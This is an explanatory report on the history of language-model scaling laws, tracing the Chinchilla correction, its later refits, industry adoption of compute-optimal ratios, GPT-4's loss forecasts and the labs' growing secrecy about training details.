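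### Why the answer took more than a year

On 26 October 2020, nine months after the scaling paper and five months after GPT-3, Gwern complained that no other developer had come near GPT-3. By his count, nobody had passed even Turing-NLG, a 17-billion-parameter model Microsoft had announced before GPT-3. When Rae and colleagues reviewed the field in December 2021, they named Jurassic-1 and MT-NLG as the dense models from other developers that were at least as large as GPT-3.

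Lack of money can't explain why the largest companies waited. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a blog post written soon after GPT-3 appeared, estimates that the model cost about $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending around $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital projects. GPT-3 would have cost any one of them less than 0.04% of that annual total.

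Gwern argues in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that OpenAI's rivals could afford to copy GPT-3 but did not believe in scaling and lacked "the courage of their convictions". He describes Google Brain as too practical for such an expensive speculation. In his view, DeepMind expected to reach general intelligence by finding the right algorithms one at a time, and saw large amounts of compute mainly as a tool for that search. OpenAI had less money than DeepMind, so it gained more from betting on an idea that others doubted.

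Independent evidence shows that people disagreed about what larger models would be worth. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop, quotes one participant who said that the growth of abilities with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". Several others expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3. *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their improvement at abstract reasoning. A reader could accept every exponent in the scaling paper and still agree with this prediction, because the exponents describe loss. An executive who agreed would not have seen even a perfectly reliable forecast of lower loss as a reason to pay for a larger model.

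Opinion of GPT-3 then changed quickly. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern recalls that many people first dismissed the model as a waste of compute for moderate gains on benchmarks. Within half a year, he writes, the text people were getting from it had impressed them for months, and researchers were claiming that its success had been obvious all along. If he is right, seeing the model work persuaded people whom the published curve had not. The response to Baidu's earlier paper also suggests this, since the paper argued publicly for planning with power laws in 2017 and more than two years passed before anyone built a model on the scale of GPT-3. The dates don't show how much OpenAI's curve influenced rivals by itself, because they had only four months to act on it before they could also see GPT-3.

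Engineering caused part of the delay. One participant in the workshop compared models like GPT-3 to large particle accelerator experiments, which need many people with different skills. Gopher's parameters and the extra numbers that the training procedure keeps for them, for example, took up 2.5 tebibytes, according to Rae and colleagues, while each of DeepMind's processor cores had 16 gibibytes of memory. DeepMind therefore needed at least 160 cores just to hold the model, and had to combine several methods of dividing the model and its data among them. Scaling laws don't help with this work. Gwern also mentions the pandemic and a shortage of GPUs, but to explain why the best AI systems had pulled so far ahead of ordinary ones, not why leading laboratories were slow.

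Some of the delay was only a delay in announcing. A commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang?* asked what had stopped Google and DeepMind from training such models privately, and added that a company close to a breakthrough would have reasons to keep quiet. Gwern considered the same possibility for DeepMind and Google Brain and thought it unlikely. Yet Rae and colleagues date MassiveText, the dataset for Gopher, to November 2020, within weeks of Gwern's complaint. DeepMind could therefore have begun training Gopher about six months after the GPT-3 paper. It did not describe the model publicly until December 2021, 19 months after that paper, and as much as a year of that gap may have been a delay in announcing.

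## 2022: the Chinchilla correction and who adopted it

On 29 March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind submitted a paper arguing that the largest language models of the time, including DeepMind's own Gopher, had far too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. A developer following OpenAI's scaling law would use most extra compute to add parameters. Under DeepMind's law, a developer with ten times the compute would multiply both parameters and training tokens by about 3.2, the square root of ten. Researchers usually call this result the Chinchilla law, after the model DeepMind trained to test it.

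### Three estimates of the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate from these runs how best to split a fixed compute budget between model size and training data.

One method used whole training curves. The researchers trained models of up to about 10 billion parameters, each size for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its parameter count and the number of tokens it had trained on by then. Plotted against compute on logarithmic scales, both quantities lie close to a straight line, and both grow as C^0.50, where C is compute.

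In another method, the researchers fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes on each, so larger models got fewer tokens. At each budget, final loss fell as model size increased, then rose again. The smallest models were too small to learn much more, and the largest used up the budget before training on enough tokens. From the lowest point at each budget, the researchers estimated that the optimal number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.49 and the optimal number of tokens as compute to the power 0.51.

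The last method fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The printed constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. E is again the irreducible loss. The middle term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the last is the loss added by training on only D tokens. The best split comes from replacing D with C/(6N) and finding the N that minimizes the loss. Parameters should then grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and tokens as C^(α/(α+β)). Hoffmann and colleagues give these exponents as 0.46 and 0.54.

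For Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. More than four-fifths of the avoidable loss comes from the shortage of text. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

Reducing loss even this slightly takes a lot of compute. By the same formula, a model with 35 billion parameters trained on 700 billion tokens would have matched Gopher's loss with about 30% of its compute. The correction was therefore worth as much to a developer as 3.4 times the compute, or nearly 11 months of growth at the historical pace of a doubling every six months, and it was free to anyone who read the paper.

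### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model for Gopher's compute budget had between 40 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The main comparison used MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects. Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%, with Chinchilla ahead in 51 subjects and behind in four. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

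In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score any model would reach by June 2023 was 63.4%. Chinchilla exceeded that score more than a year before that date.

This was close to the kind of test a planning rule needs, because the researchers chose Chinchilla's size using models trained with a small fraction of the compute, then trained the full model. The largest of the nine fixed budgets was about 1/190 of Gopher's compute. But this was only one comparison, and Chinchilla also differed from Gopher in its optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), in the precision of some stored numbers, and slightly in its tokenizer and mix of text. In a separate test on a 680-million-parameter model, the changes to the optimizer and precision clearly helped on their own, so some of the gain in scores probably came from them rather than from the ratio of tokens to parameters.

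A smaller experiment isolates the ratio better. For a budget of 10^21 FLOP, the optimal model size was 4.68 billion parameters under OpenAI's law and 2.86 billion under DeepMind's. Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models of roughly these sizes with the same batch size, learning rate and proportions, and the smaller one had the lower final loss.

Chinchilla also had a commercial advantage. A model with a quarter of the parameters needs about a quarter of the compute for each token it produces, so it is much cheaper to run for customers. Even a company that cared little about reducing loss by a few hundredths had a reason to prefer DeepMind's ratio.

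### A planning table up to 10 trillion parameters

The paper also contains a table that a developer could use almost directly. For each model size, it lists the compute at which that size is the best choice and the number of tokens to train on. The last column here is calculated by division.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute relative to Gopher | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
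| 400 million | 1.92 × 10^19 | 1/29,968 | 8.0 billion | 20 |
| 1 billion | 1.21 × 10^20 | 1/4,761 | 20.2 billion | 20 |
| 10 billion | 1.23 × 10^22 | 1/46 | 205.1 billion | 21 |
| 67 billion | 5.76 × 10^23 | 1 | 1.5 trillion | 22 |
| 175 billion | 3.85 × 10^24 | 6.7 | 3.7 trillion | 21 |
| 280 billion | 9.90 × 10^24 | 17.2 | 5.9 trillion | 21 |
| 520 billion | 3.43 × 10^25 | 59.5 | 11.0 trillion | 21 |
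| 1 trillion | 1.27 × 10^26 | 221.3 | 21.2 trillion | 21 |
| 10 trillion | 1.30 × 10^28 | 22,515.9 | 216.2 trillion | 22 |

Suppose a company in 2022 had ten times Gopher's compute budget. Both numbers in the 67-billion row grow by the square root of ten, to about 210 billion parameters and 4.7 trillion tokens. If the company had instead scaled up from Gopher using OpenAI's exponents, it would have trained a model with 1.5 trillion parameters on about 560 billion tokens. DeepMind's formula predicts a loss of 1.86 for the smaller model and 1.93 for the larger one. The larger model would have used ten times Chinchilla's compute and done barely better than Chinchilla.

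A developer following OpenAI's law needed enough chips and memory to hold an enormous model, while one following DeepMind's table needed text. The table's figure of 4.7 trillion tokens was twice the size of MassiveText, DeepMind's whole dataset, and Chinchilla had already trained on the Wikipedia part of MassiveText more than three times. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore concluded that collecting large, high-quality datasets would be central to any further scaling.

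The table's figures are approximate, and the text below it gives different ones: 4.2 trillion tokens rather than 3.7 trillion for a 175-billion-parameter model, and 6.8 trillion rather than 5.9 trillion for a 280-billion-parameter model. The last row's compute budget is more than four million times the largest of the nine fixed budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues warn about extrapolating so far, and they noticed a slight curve in their results, which suggests that the best large models may be even smaller than the table implies.

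### Why OpenAI's answer was different

Hoffmann and colleagues gave two explanations for the disagreement. The main one was the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warmup and then lower it gradually, and a model reaches its best loss only as the rate comes down. OpenAI had used one schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every model. A loss measured partway through such a run is worse than the same model would have reached on a schedule that ended there, so shorter runs looked less effective than they were. The other explanation was that many of OpenAI's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million.

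Two groups tested these explanations in 2024 and found that the gradual lowering of the learning rate had little to do with it. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, rebuilt OpenAI's experiment with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and then corrected it one step at a time, in more than 900 runs. They started from OpenAI's raw exponent of 0.88. (OpenAI's researchers had suspected that their batches were too large for small models and had adjusted this figure to the better-known 0.73.) On one of the two datasets, the exponent for model size changed like this:

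| Change to the experiment | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and other settings for each model, with a constant learning rate after warmup | 0.50 |

The last layer of a language model scores every token in the vocabulary, which has about 50,000 tokens in these models. OpenAI left that layer out when it counted model size. The omission hardly matters for a large model, but the layer makes up 94% of the smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained, compared with 8% of the largest. Their largest model is 174 times the size of the smallest with the layer included, but about 2,500 times without it. Leaving the layer out therefore makes the best model size seem to grow much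 faster with compute than it really does.

The warmup distorted the results in the same direction. It lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model, and on the smallest budgets the best run ended before the warmup did. Small models therefore needed extra tokens to get past it. At larger budgets this problem disappeared, so the best number of tokens grew only slowly and nearly all the extra compute seemed to belong in parameters. OpenAI's fixed batch of about 520,000 tokens was also a problem, because it gave the best small models only a few hundred weight updates in the whole run.

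In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) gave a simpler explanation, based mostly on calculation. They assumed DeepMind's formula was correct and calculated the exponent someone would have found by studying only models of OpenAI's sizes and counting parameters as OpenAI did, without the tables that represent tokens and their positions. The result was between 0.74 and 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out those tables.

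The two papers agree that the way of counting mattered most, but disagree on whether it explains everything. Porian and colleagues point out that Pearce and Song missed the warmup problem, and so arrived at OpenAI's adjusted figure rather than the raw one. Porian and colleagues also ran experiments about a thousand times larger. Their account therefore seems more complete, although they tuned their settings for runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which could have tilted the result towards DeepMind's ratio. They checked for this and expect the effect to be small.

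Pearce and Song trace a related disagreement to OpenAI's curve for loss against compute, which has no floor, while DeepMind's formula does. If a developer at Chinchilla's level bought ten times the compute, its loss would fall from 1.94 to 1.86 under DeepMind's formula, or about 4%, compared with 11% under OpenAI's curve. The correction therefore made a large training run more efficient but reduced the fall in total loss that a company could expect from the next one.

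In a reply to Cleo Nardo's 2022 post, *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, the commenter jacob_cannell wrote that Chinchilla should mainly reduce confidence in the generality and usefulness of scaling laws. The history partly supports him. OpenAI's curve for loss had held up well when it trained GPT-3, but its advice on how to divide the compute budget came from mistakes in counting and tuning whose effects disappear at large scale. The results from small models fit a smooth line despite these mistakes, and developers relied on the advice for two years.

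### The error in DeepMind's own formula

DeepMind's paper also contained a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried to replicate the fit of the formula. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 245 runs from a scatter plot in its paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its point and its loss from the point's colour.

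The printed formula fitted those points badly. At Chinchilla's compute budget, it implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind's other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The formula's stated margin of error was also far too small. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would need about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably made fewer than 500.

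One of the paper's lead authors confirmed that the poor fit came from the fitting program, which had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before reaching the best answer. Rounding made the published formula even less accurate. The exponent printed as 0.28 was really 0.2849, a difference that changes the formula's last term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

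With the fit repeated properly, the formula becomes

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

and agrees with the other two methods at about 20 tokens per parameter. The predictions for the models discussed above change as follows, using the unrounded constants for the new fit:

| Model | Parameters / tokens (billions) | Loss, printed formula | Loss, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 / 300 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
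| Chinchilla | 70 / 1,400 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Gopher's compute, OpenAI's exponents | 1,500 / 560 | 1.93 | 1.95 |
| Ten times Gopher's compute, DeepMind's table | 210 / 4,700 | 1.86 | 1.92 |

Under the corrected formula, DeepMind's ratio is still better than OpenAI's, but by a smaller margin. A model trained at 20 tokens per parameter matches Gopher with about half of Gopher's compute, not 30%. The published correction is therefore worth about six months of growth in compute instead of 11.

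There is no sign that any developer changed its plans because of the new fit. Most had no reason to, because the new fit still supported the rule people had taken from the paper, 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers who had used the paper's printed constants in their own calculations had more to correct. Besiroglu and colleagues mention theories of why scaling laws exist and research on balancing the cost of training a model against the cost of running it.

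For budgets above 10^26 FLOP, the corrected fit is still compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, a range wide enough to matter to a company planning a very expensive run. A developer that wanted a narrower range had to pay for its own experiments, and the leading laboratories could afford many more than anyone else.

### Whether a rival had already found it

DeepMind must have known the corrected scaling law some time before March 2022, because it had to finish the smaller runs before it could choose Chinchilla's size, and then train Chinchilla. Establishing whether another laboratory also knew it by then would require a dated document or a first-hand account, and the three papers that re-examined the law in 2024 cite neither.

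Cost would not have stopped developers from testing OpenAI's recommended model size earlier. DeepMind's direct comparison at 10^21 FLOP showed that this size was too large, using two runs that each took less than 1/500 of Gopher's compute. In 2024, Porian and colleagues used about half a per cent of Chinchilla's compute for all their experiments, and their fit predicted the best model size for Chinchilla's budget to within 15%. They already knew which answer to look for, but a rich company in 2021 could have spent a hundred times as much on the same question.

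A company that found the answer would also have had a commercial reason to keep it secret, so the lack of an earlier paper proves little. The models are slightly better evidence. Google shared a parent company with DeepMind, yet the PaLM model it announced in April 2022 was trained on about 1.4 tokens per parameter. If the result had been circulating privately among the leading laboratories, Google would have been one of the most likely to hear of it in time, but it evidently did not use it to plan PaLM.

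### Who changed their ratios

DeepMind did not release Chinchilla, but it publicized the method widely. Two weeks after submitting the paper, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) published *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* on the company's website.

Large models built on the old pattern kept appearing for the rest of the year. Porian and colleagues include OPT, from Meta, and BLOOM, from an international group of researchers, among the models whose size OpenAI's law influenced. The OPT and BLOOM papers came out in May and November 2022, and each described a model about as large as GPT-3. A team has to settle a model's size before starting a training run that can last for months, so these releases don't show that the developers rejected DeepMind's result.

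The new ratio became visible in 2023:

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |
| LLaMA, largest | Meta | February 2023 | 65 | 1,400 | 22 |
| LLaMA, smallest | Meta | February 2023 | 6.7 | 1,000 | 149 |
| Cerebras-GPT, largest | Cerebras | March 2023 | 13 | about 260 | 20 |
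| PaLM 2 | Google | May 2023 | undisclosed | undisclosed | unknown |

Meta's change is the most striking. Nine months after describing a 175-billion-parameter model, it released the LLaMA family, whose largest model was little more than a third of that size. But the largest LLaMA is close to Chinchilla in size and was trained on exactly the same number of tokens, so Meta could have been copying a successful model rather than applying a law, just as earlier developers had copied GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. The smaller LLaMA models clearly departed from the law. By DeepMind's table, a model of 6.7 billion parameters should get about 140 billion tokens, but Meta used seven times as many because it wanted a small model that was cheap to run.

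Cerebras, a company that makes AI chips, followed the law much more literally. It trained seven models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. Copying Chinchilla's settings would not produce this pattern, because the number of tokens rises in proportion to parameters across the whole family. The pattern is strong evidence that a published ratio determined how another company trained its models, though it is weak evidence about the race between the leading laboratories, because Cerebras was demonstrating its hardware and its largest model had less than a fifth of Chinchilla's parameters.

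The PaLM 2 technical report describes Google's own scaling experiments, which found, as DeepMind had, that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. Besiroglu and colleagues count this as a replication and say Google's later Gemini models also followed DeepMind's findings. Neither example is fully independent of DeepMind, since Google merged it with its other main AI group in April 2023, a month before announcing PaLM 2.

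Together, these models are better evidence that publication had an effect than the cluster around GPT-3. Ratios that had stayed below about five tokens per parameter rose to 20 or more at Meta and Cerebras within a year of a paper recommending about 20. A growing supply of text or a wish for cheaper models could explain a rise, but not why Cerebras chose 20 for all seven sizes. The companies all moved to higher ratios, but they did not reach the same scale at the same time. Meta matched Chinchilla's scale almost a year after DeepMind, and Cerebras did not try to.

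Google's report also shows a limit on what rivals could still learn from one another. Google stated that the largest PaLM 2 model was significantly smaller than the largest PaLM model and used more training compute, which implies many more tokens per parameter than PaLM's 1.4. But Google withheld the model's exact size, so competitors could learn that Google agreed with the law but not which row of the table it had reached.

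## 2023 onward: GPT-4's forecast and the withdrawal of training details

On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a report that described a successful forecast of a very large training run but left out nearly everything a competitor would have wanted to know about the run. Google followed OpenAI's example two months later when it withheld the size of PaLM 2.

### A forecast from runs 10,000 times smaller

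A developer can tune a small model by training it repeatedly with different settings, but this is not feasible for a model as large as GPT-4. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI explains that it therefore built training methods that behave predictably across scales, and used scaling laws to check that they did.

The formula for loss was

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here c is the irreducible loss, and b is negative. OpenAI fitted the curve to smaller models trained by the same method, using at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's run began, OpenAI extended the curve to the full compute budget without looking at any partial results. The final loss was very close to the prediction.

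For comparison, OpenAI had tested its 2020 curve with GPT-3, which used about 270 times the compute of the largest model used to fit that curve. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is right, the largest model used to fit the curve for GPT-4's forecast took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1% of GPT-3's compute. A hundred runs of that size would have added only 1% to GPT-4's compute, which is little compute for finding out early whether a run is going wrong.

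GPT-4's forecast is better evidence that loss is predictable than anything published before it, but outsiders have to trust OpenAI that the forecast came first, because the company published it together with the result. OpenAI also measured the loss on its own private code, so nobody else could repeat the measurement. A company whose forecast had failed would have had much less reason to write about it.

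### Forecasting coding ability

OpenAI also tried to forecast something closer to a useful skill. HumanEval is a set of programming problems in which a model has to write short Python functions. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that, across a group of problems, the pass rate approximately follows

−average of log(pass rate) = α·C^−k

where α and k are positive constants. The left side is zero for a model that always succeeds and grows as the model fails more often. Suppose, with numbers invented for the example, that a thousand times the compute cuts it from 2.0 to 0.5. The typical pass rate then rises from 14% to 61%. A smooth curve in logarithms can therefore hide a large practical change, and a developer who had fitted the curve could see the change coming.

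The models in this fit used at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. It published the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It says the other five forecasts were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 scored below the prediction on the easiest group.

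The method only works on problems that the small models can sometimes solve, because a pass rate of zero has an infinite logarithm and leaves nothing to extrapolate. OpenAI therefore restricted the law to problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It suspected that the law holds for harder problems too, but had no way to check. OpenAI could use the forecast to predict how much better GPT-4 would get at problems small models already solved occasionally, but not to predict abilities that small models lacked completely, which are the ones people most want to know about in advance.

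OpenAI wrote that some capabilities "remain hard to predict". Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was a good decision when the outcome suggests the opposite. Earlier models had become worse at this task as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from their results would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

OpenAI published no forecast for the report's best-known results. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. Both models got 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature. OpenAI may have predicted some of these results privately, but its published formulas gave no reason to expect a huge gain on the bar exam and no gain on the literature exam.

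### What OpenAI withheld

The GPT-3 paper gave the size of each of its eight models and the number of tokens they were trained on. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives neither figure for GPT-4, and it also omits the hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It said it planned to give more details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

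Even the scaling charts omit the absolute amount of compute. OpenAI set GPT-4's compute to 1 on the horizontal axis and expressed every smaller run as a fraction of it. It also published the curve's formula without values for the constants a, b and c. Competitors could see that the curve had held over a factor of 10,000 in compute, but not how much compute they would need to reach the same point.

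### How far an outsider could get

In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, an independent forecaster tried to predict the model using only public information. The attempt is a good measure of how useful the published scaling laws were to someone outside OpenAI.

The forecaster first estimated GPT-4's training compute. OpenAI was known to have had a machine with 10,000 GPUs since 2020, so the forecaster assumed that training used between 2,000 and 15,000 GPUs for one to six months. The median estimate was 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, with a 50% chance that the true figure was between 3.2 and 9.7 × 10^24. For about that much compute, DeepMind's published tables suggested roughly 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, and DeepMind's formula gave such a model a loss of 1.87. The forecaster converted this loss into a score on MMLU, the 57-subject exam benchmark, by fitting a straight line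 to the calculated losses and actual scores of five older models.

| | Forecast, February 2023 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.6 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25, estimated by Epoch AI |
| Loss by DeepMind's printed formula | 1.87 | 1.83, calculated from Epoch AI's compute |
| MMLU score | 79% | 86.4%, reported by OpenAI |

The compute forecast was too low by a factor of 3.7, or about 11 months of growth at the historical pace. The forecaster expected GPT-4 to score 79% on MMLU, and it scored 86.4%. That error of about 7 points was modestly better than the 11-point error from assuming no improvement on the best earlier score, 75.2%.

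Some of the error came from not knowing OpenAI's compute and some from the method. Repeating the calculation with Epoch AI's compute estimate instead of the forecaster's guess helps separate the two, as does replacing DeepMind's printed formula with Besiroglu and colleagues' 2024 correction. The right-hand column assumes 20 tokens per parameter, which gives about 420 billion parameters and 8.4 trillion tokens.

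| Predicted MMLU score | Forecaster's guess at the inputs | Epoch AI's compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's printed formula | 79% | 87% |
| Corrected formula | 73% | 79% |

The hidden compute accounts for 6 to 8 points of the miss with either formula. That seems to explain the whole miss with the printed formula, but with the corrected one, an outsider who knew the compute would still have been 7 points too low. The printed formula's near-perfect 87% is therefore probably luck rather than evidence that the law was right and only the inputs were wrong.

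The step from loss to score is the weakest. GPT-3 and Gopher have almost the same calculated loss, 2.00 and 1.99, yet GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU and Gopher scored 60.0%. Differences in training data or in how the developers ran the test could explain such a gap, but the formula includes only parameters and tokens. The straight line also fails at low losses. It reaches 100% at a loss of 1.77, so it predicts impossible scores between there and the formula's minimum loss of 1.69.

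No scaling law could have predicted GPT-4's design. The forecaster expected a text-only model that used all its parameters for every token. But GPT-4 also accepts images, and it seems to be a mixture of experts, like Google's Switch Transformer, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

### Leaks and estimates

That description of the design comes from a leak. In July 2023, four months after the release, SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, published what it said were GPT-4's specifications. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), the model had about 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 experts of roughly 111 billion each. Two experts handled each token, so only about 222 billion of the experts' parameters would be used at a time, which is much closer to the forecaster's 175 billion than 1.8 trillion is.

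GPT-4's speed and price also provided evidence about its architecture. SemiAnalysis calculated that eight H100s, Nvidia's best chips at the time, could not run a dense trillion-parameter model at 33 tokens per second. OpenAI was selling GPT-4 at about human reading speed for $0.06 per thousand tokens, using older chips. If the model had more than a trillion parameters, it could not be using all of them for every token. Any competitor with good engineers could have done the same arithmetic if it knew the model's approximate size.

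SemiAnalysis concluded that OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret because others could replicate it, not because it endangered humanity. This is an outsider's opinion about motive, and both reasons could apply, since a design that rivals can easily copy could also spread to careless developers. OpenAI itself named competition as a reason.

Outsiders have had less information about most later models. Epoch AI has listed 33 models, released or announced up to mid-2025, that were probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Nineteen of them come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and none of those has Epoch AI's "high-precision" label, which it gives to nine models from other companies, including Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Epoch AI gives no compute estimate for eight of the OpenAI and Google models, including o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

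When a company discloses too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI often estimates it from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating compute to score among models whose compute is known, and reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. The final estimate is the median across tests. When Epoch AI tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times its true compute.

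An error by a factor of 2.2 in a compute estimate changes the predicted loss by only about 4%, using OpenAI's exponent of 0.05. But it equals nearly seven months of growth at the historical pace, which matters a good deal to a company trying to work out how far behind it is. The method also assumes that compute and scores are correlated, so nobody can use these estimates to test whether they are.

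OpenAI could have settled the question for GPT-4 by disclosing very little. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) asks developers for their training compute to only one significant figure in its Foundation Model Transparency Index. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), an assessment of GPT-4 from May of that year, gives the model zero for compute, amount and type of hardware, length of development, and dataset size. It gives a point for naming Microsoft as the owner of the hardware. OpenAI had made no new disclosure on any of these items in the 14 months since the release.

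### New rules at Google

Google began restricting what it published shortly before GPT-4 came out. In February 2023, Jeff Dean, its longtime head of AI, told his staff to hold off on sharing their work outside the company, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. His researchers had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. Under the new policy, they could publish a paper only after Google had been able to use its findings in products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which draws on the same report. One reason was a worry inside Google that its papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT.

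That worry is useful evidence about the effect of publication because Google had the most to lose. Its managers evidently believed that rivals were learning from its papers, and believed it strongly enough to change a policy its researchers valued. But they were worried about Google's research in general, and nothing in these reports singles out scaling laws.

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told an interviewer that the company had been "wrong" to share its research so widely. According to Fox Business, he argued on safety grounds that giving AI away makes no sense if it is going to become extremely powerful.

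DeepMind later tightened its own publication rules. In spring 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that stricter vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish there. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the scientists said the company wanted to protect its lead. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that work DeepMind considers strategic now has to wait six months before publication, and that one researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind had held back research in which Google's models did worse than others and research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. All three articles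 depend on the same Financial Times report and its unnamed sources, so they don't corroborate one another.

A six-month wait would only delay the release of a result like the Chinchilla law. If the rule had applied in 2022 and DeepMind had considered the paper strategic, the paper would have come out in September instead of March. For those six months, DeepMind would have kept to itself an advantage worth about six months of growth in compute. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, and such a run takes so long to prepare that Meta could hardly have planned it around a paper only five months old.

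Google has also been slow to publish documents it had promised. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety testing. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that one was "forthcoming", but Google still had not published it a week later. OpenAI published the equivalent document for its Deep Research model weeks late.

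### Compute multipliers

The details that laboratories now guard include improvements in method or engineering that give the same result as using more compute. Scaling laws do not contain these improvements, which Dario Amodei, who guided OpenAI's 2020 scaling work and now runs Anthropic, calls compute multipliers. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he gives the example of a 2x multiplier that lets a company reach 40% on a coding test for $5 million instead of $10 million. He says that every leading company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes finds one of about 2x, and very occasionally finds one of about 10x.

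In a scaling law, a multiplier of m replaces compute C with m × C. At OpenAI's exponent, a 2x multiplier lowers the loss by 3.4% and a 1.2x multiplier lowers it by just under 1%. Outsiders can barely detect one improvement of 1.2x, but improvements compound, and four of that size multiply to slightly more than 2x.

The multipliers also make an old curve misleading. Amodei cites his team's 2020 estimate that better algorithms increased effective compute about 1.68x a year. He guesses that the rate had risen to about 4x by January 2025, although his guess may include gains from hardware. A rival that knew exactly how many FLOP Anthropic had used but applied a curve two years out of date would underestimate the effective compute by a factor of 2.8 at the older rate and 16 at the newer one, and the second error is larger than the one the forecaster made about GPT-4's hardware.

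Amodei gives the typical sizes of these multipliers but describes none of Anthropic's own. He writes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars but declines to give an exact figure. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, the host asked him whether China could build a competitive laboratory if it obtained Anthropic's blueprints or code. Amodei said this concerned him and was one reason the company worked so hard on cybersecurity. He said that two people had to approve any access to the model's weights, which are its trained parameters, and that the company took other measures he did not want an adversary to know about. He conceded that none of this would stop a very determined state.

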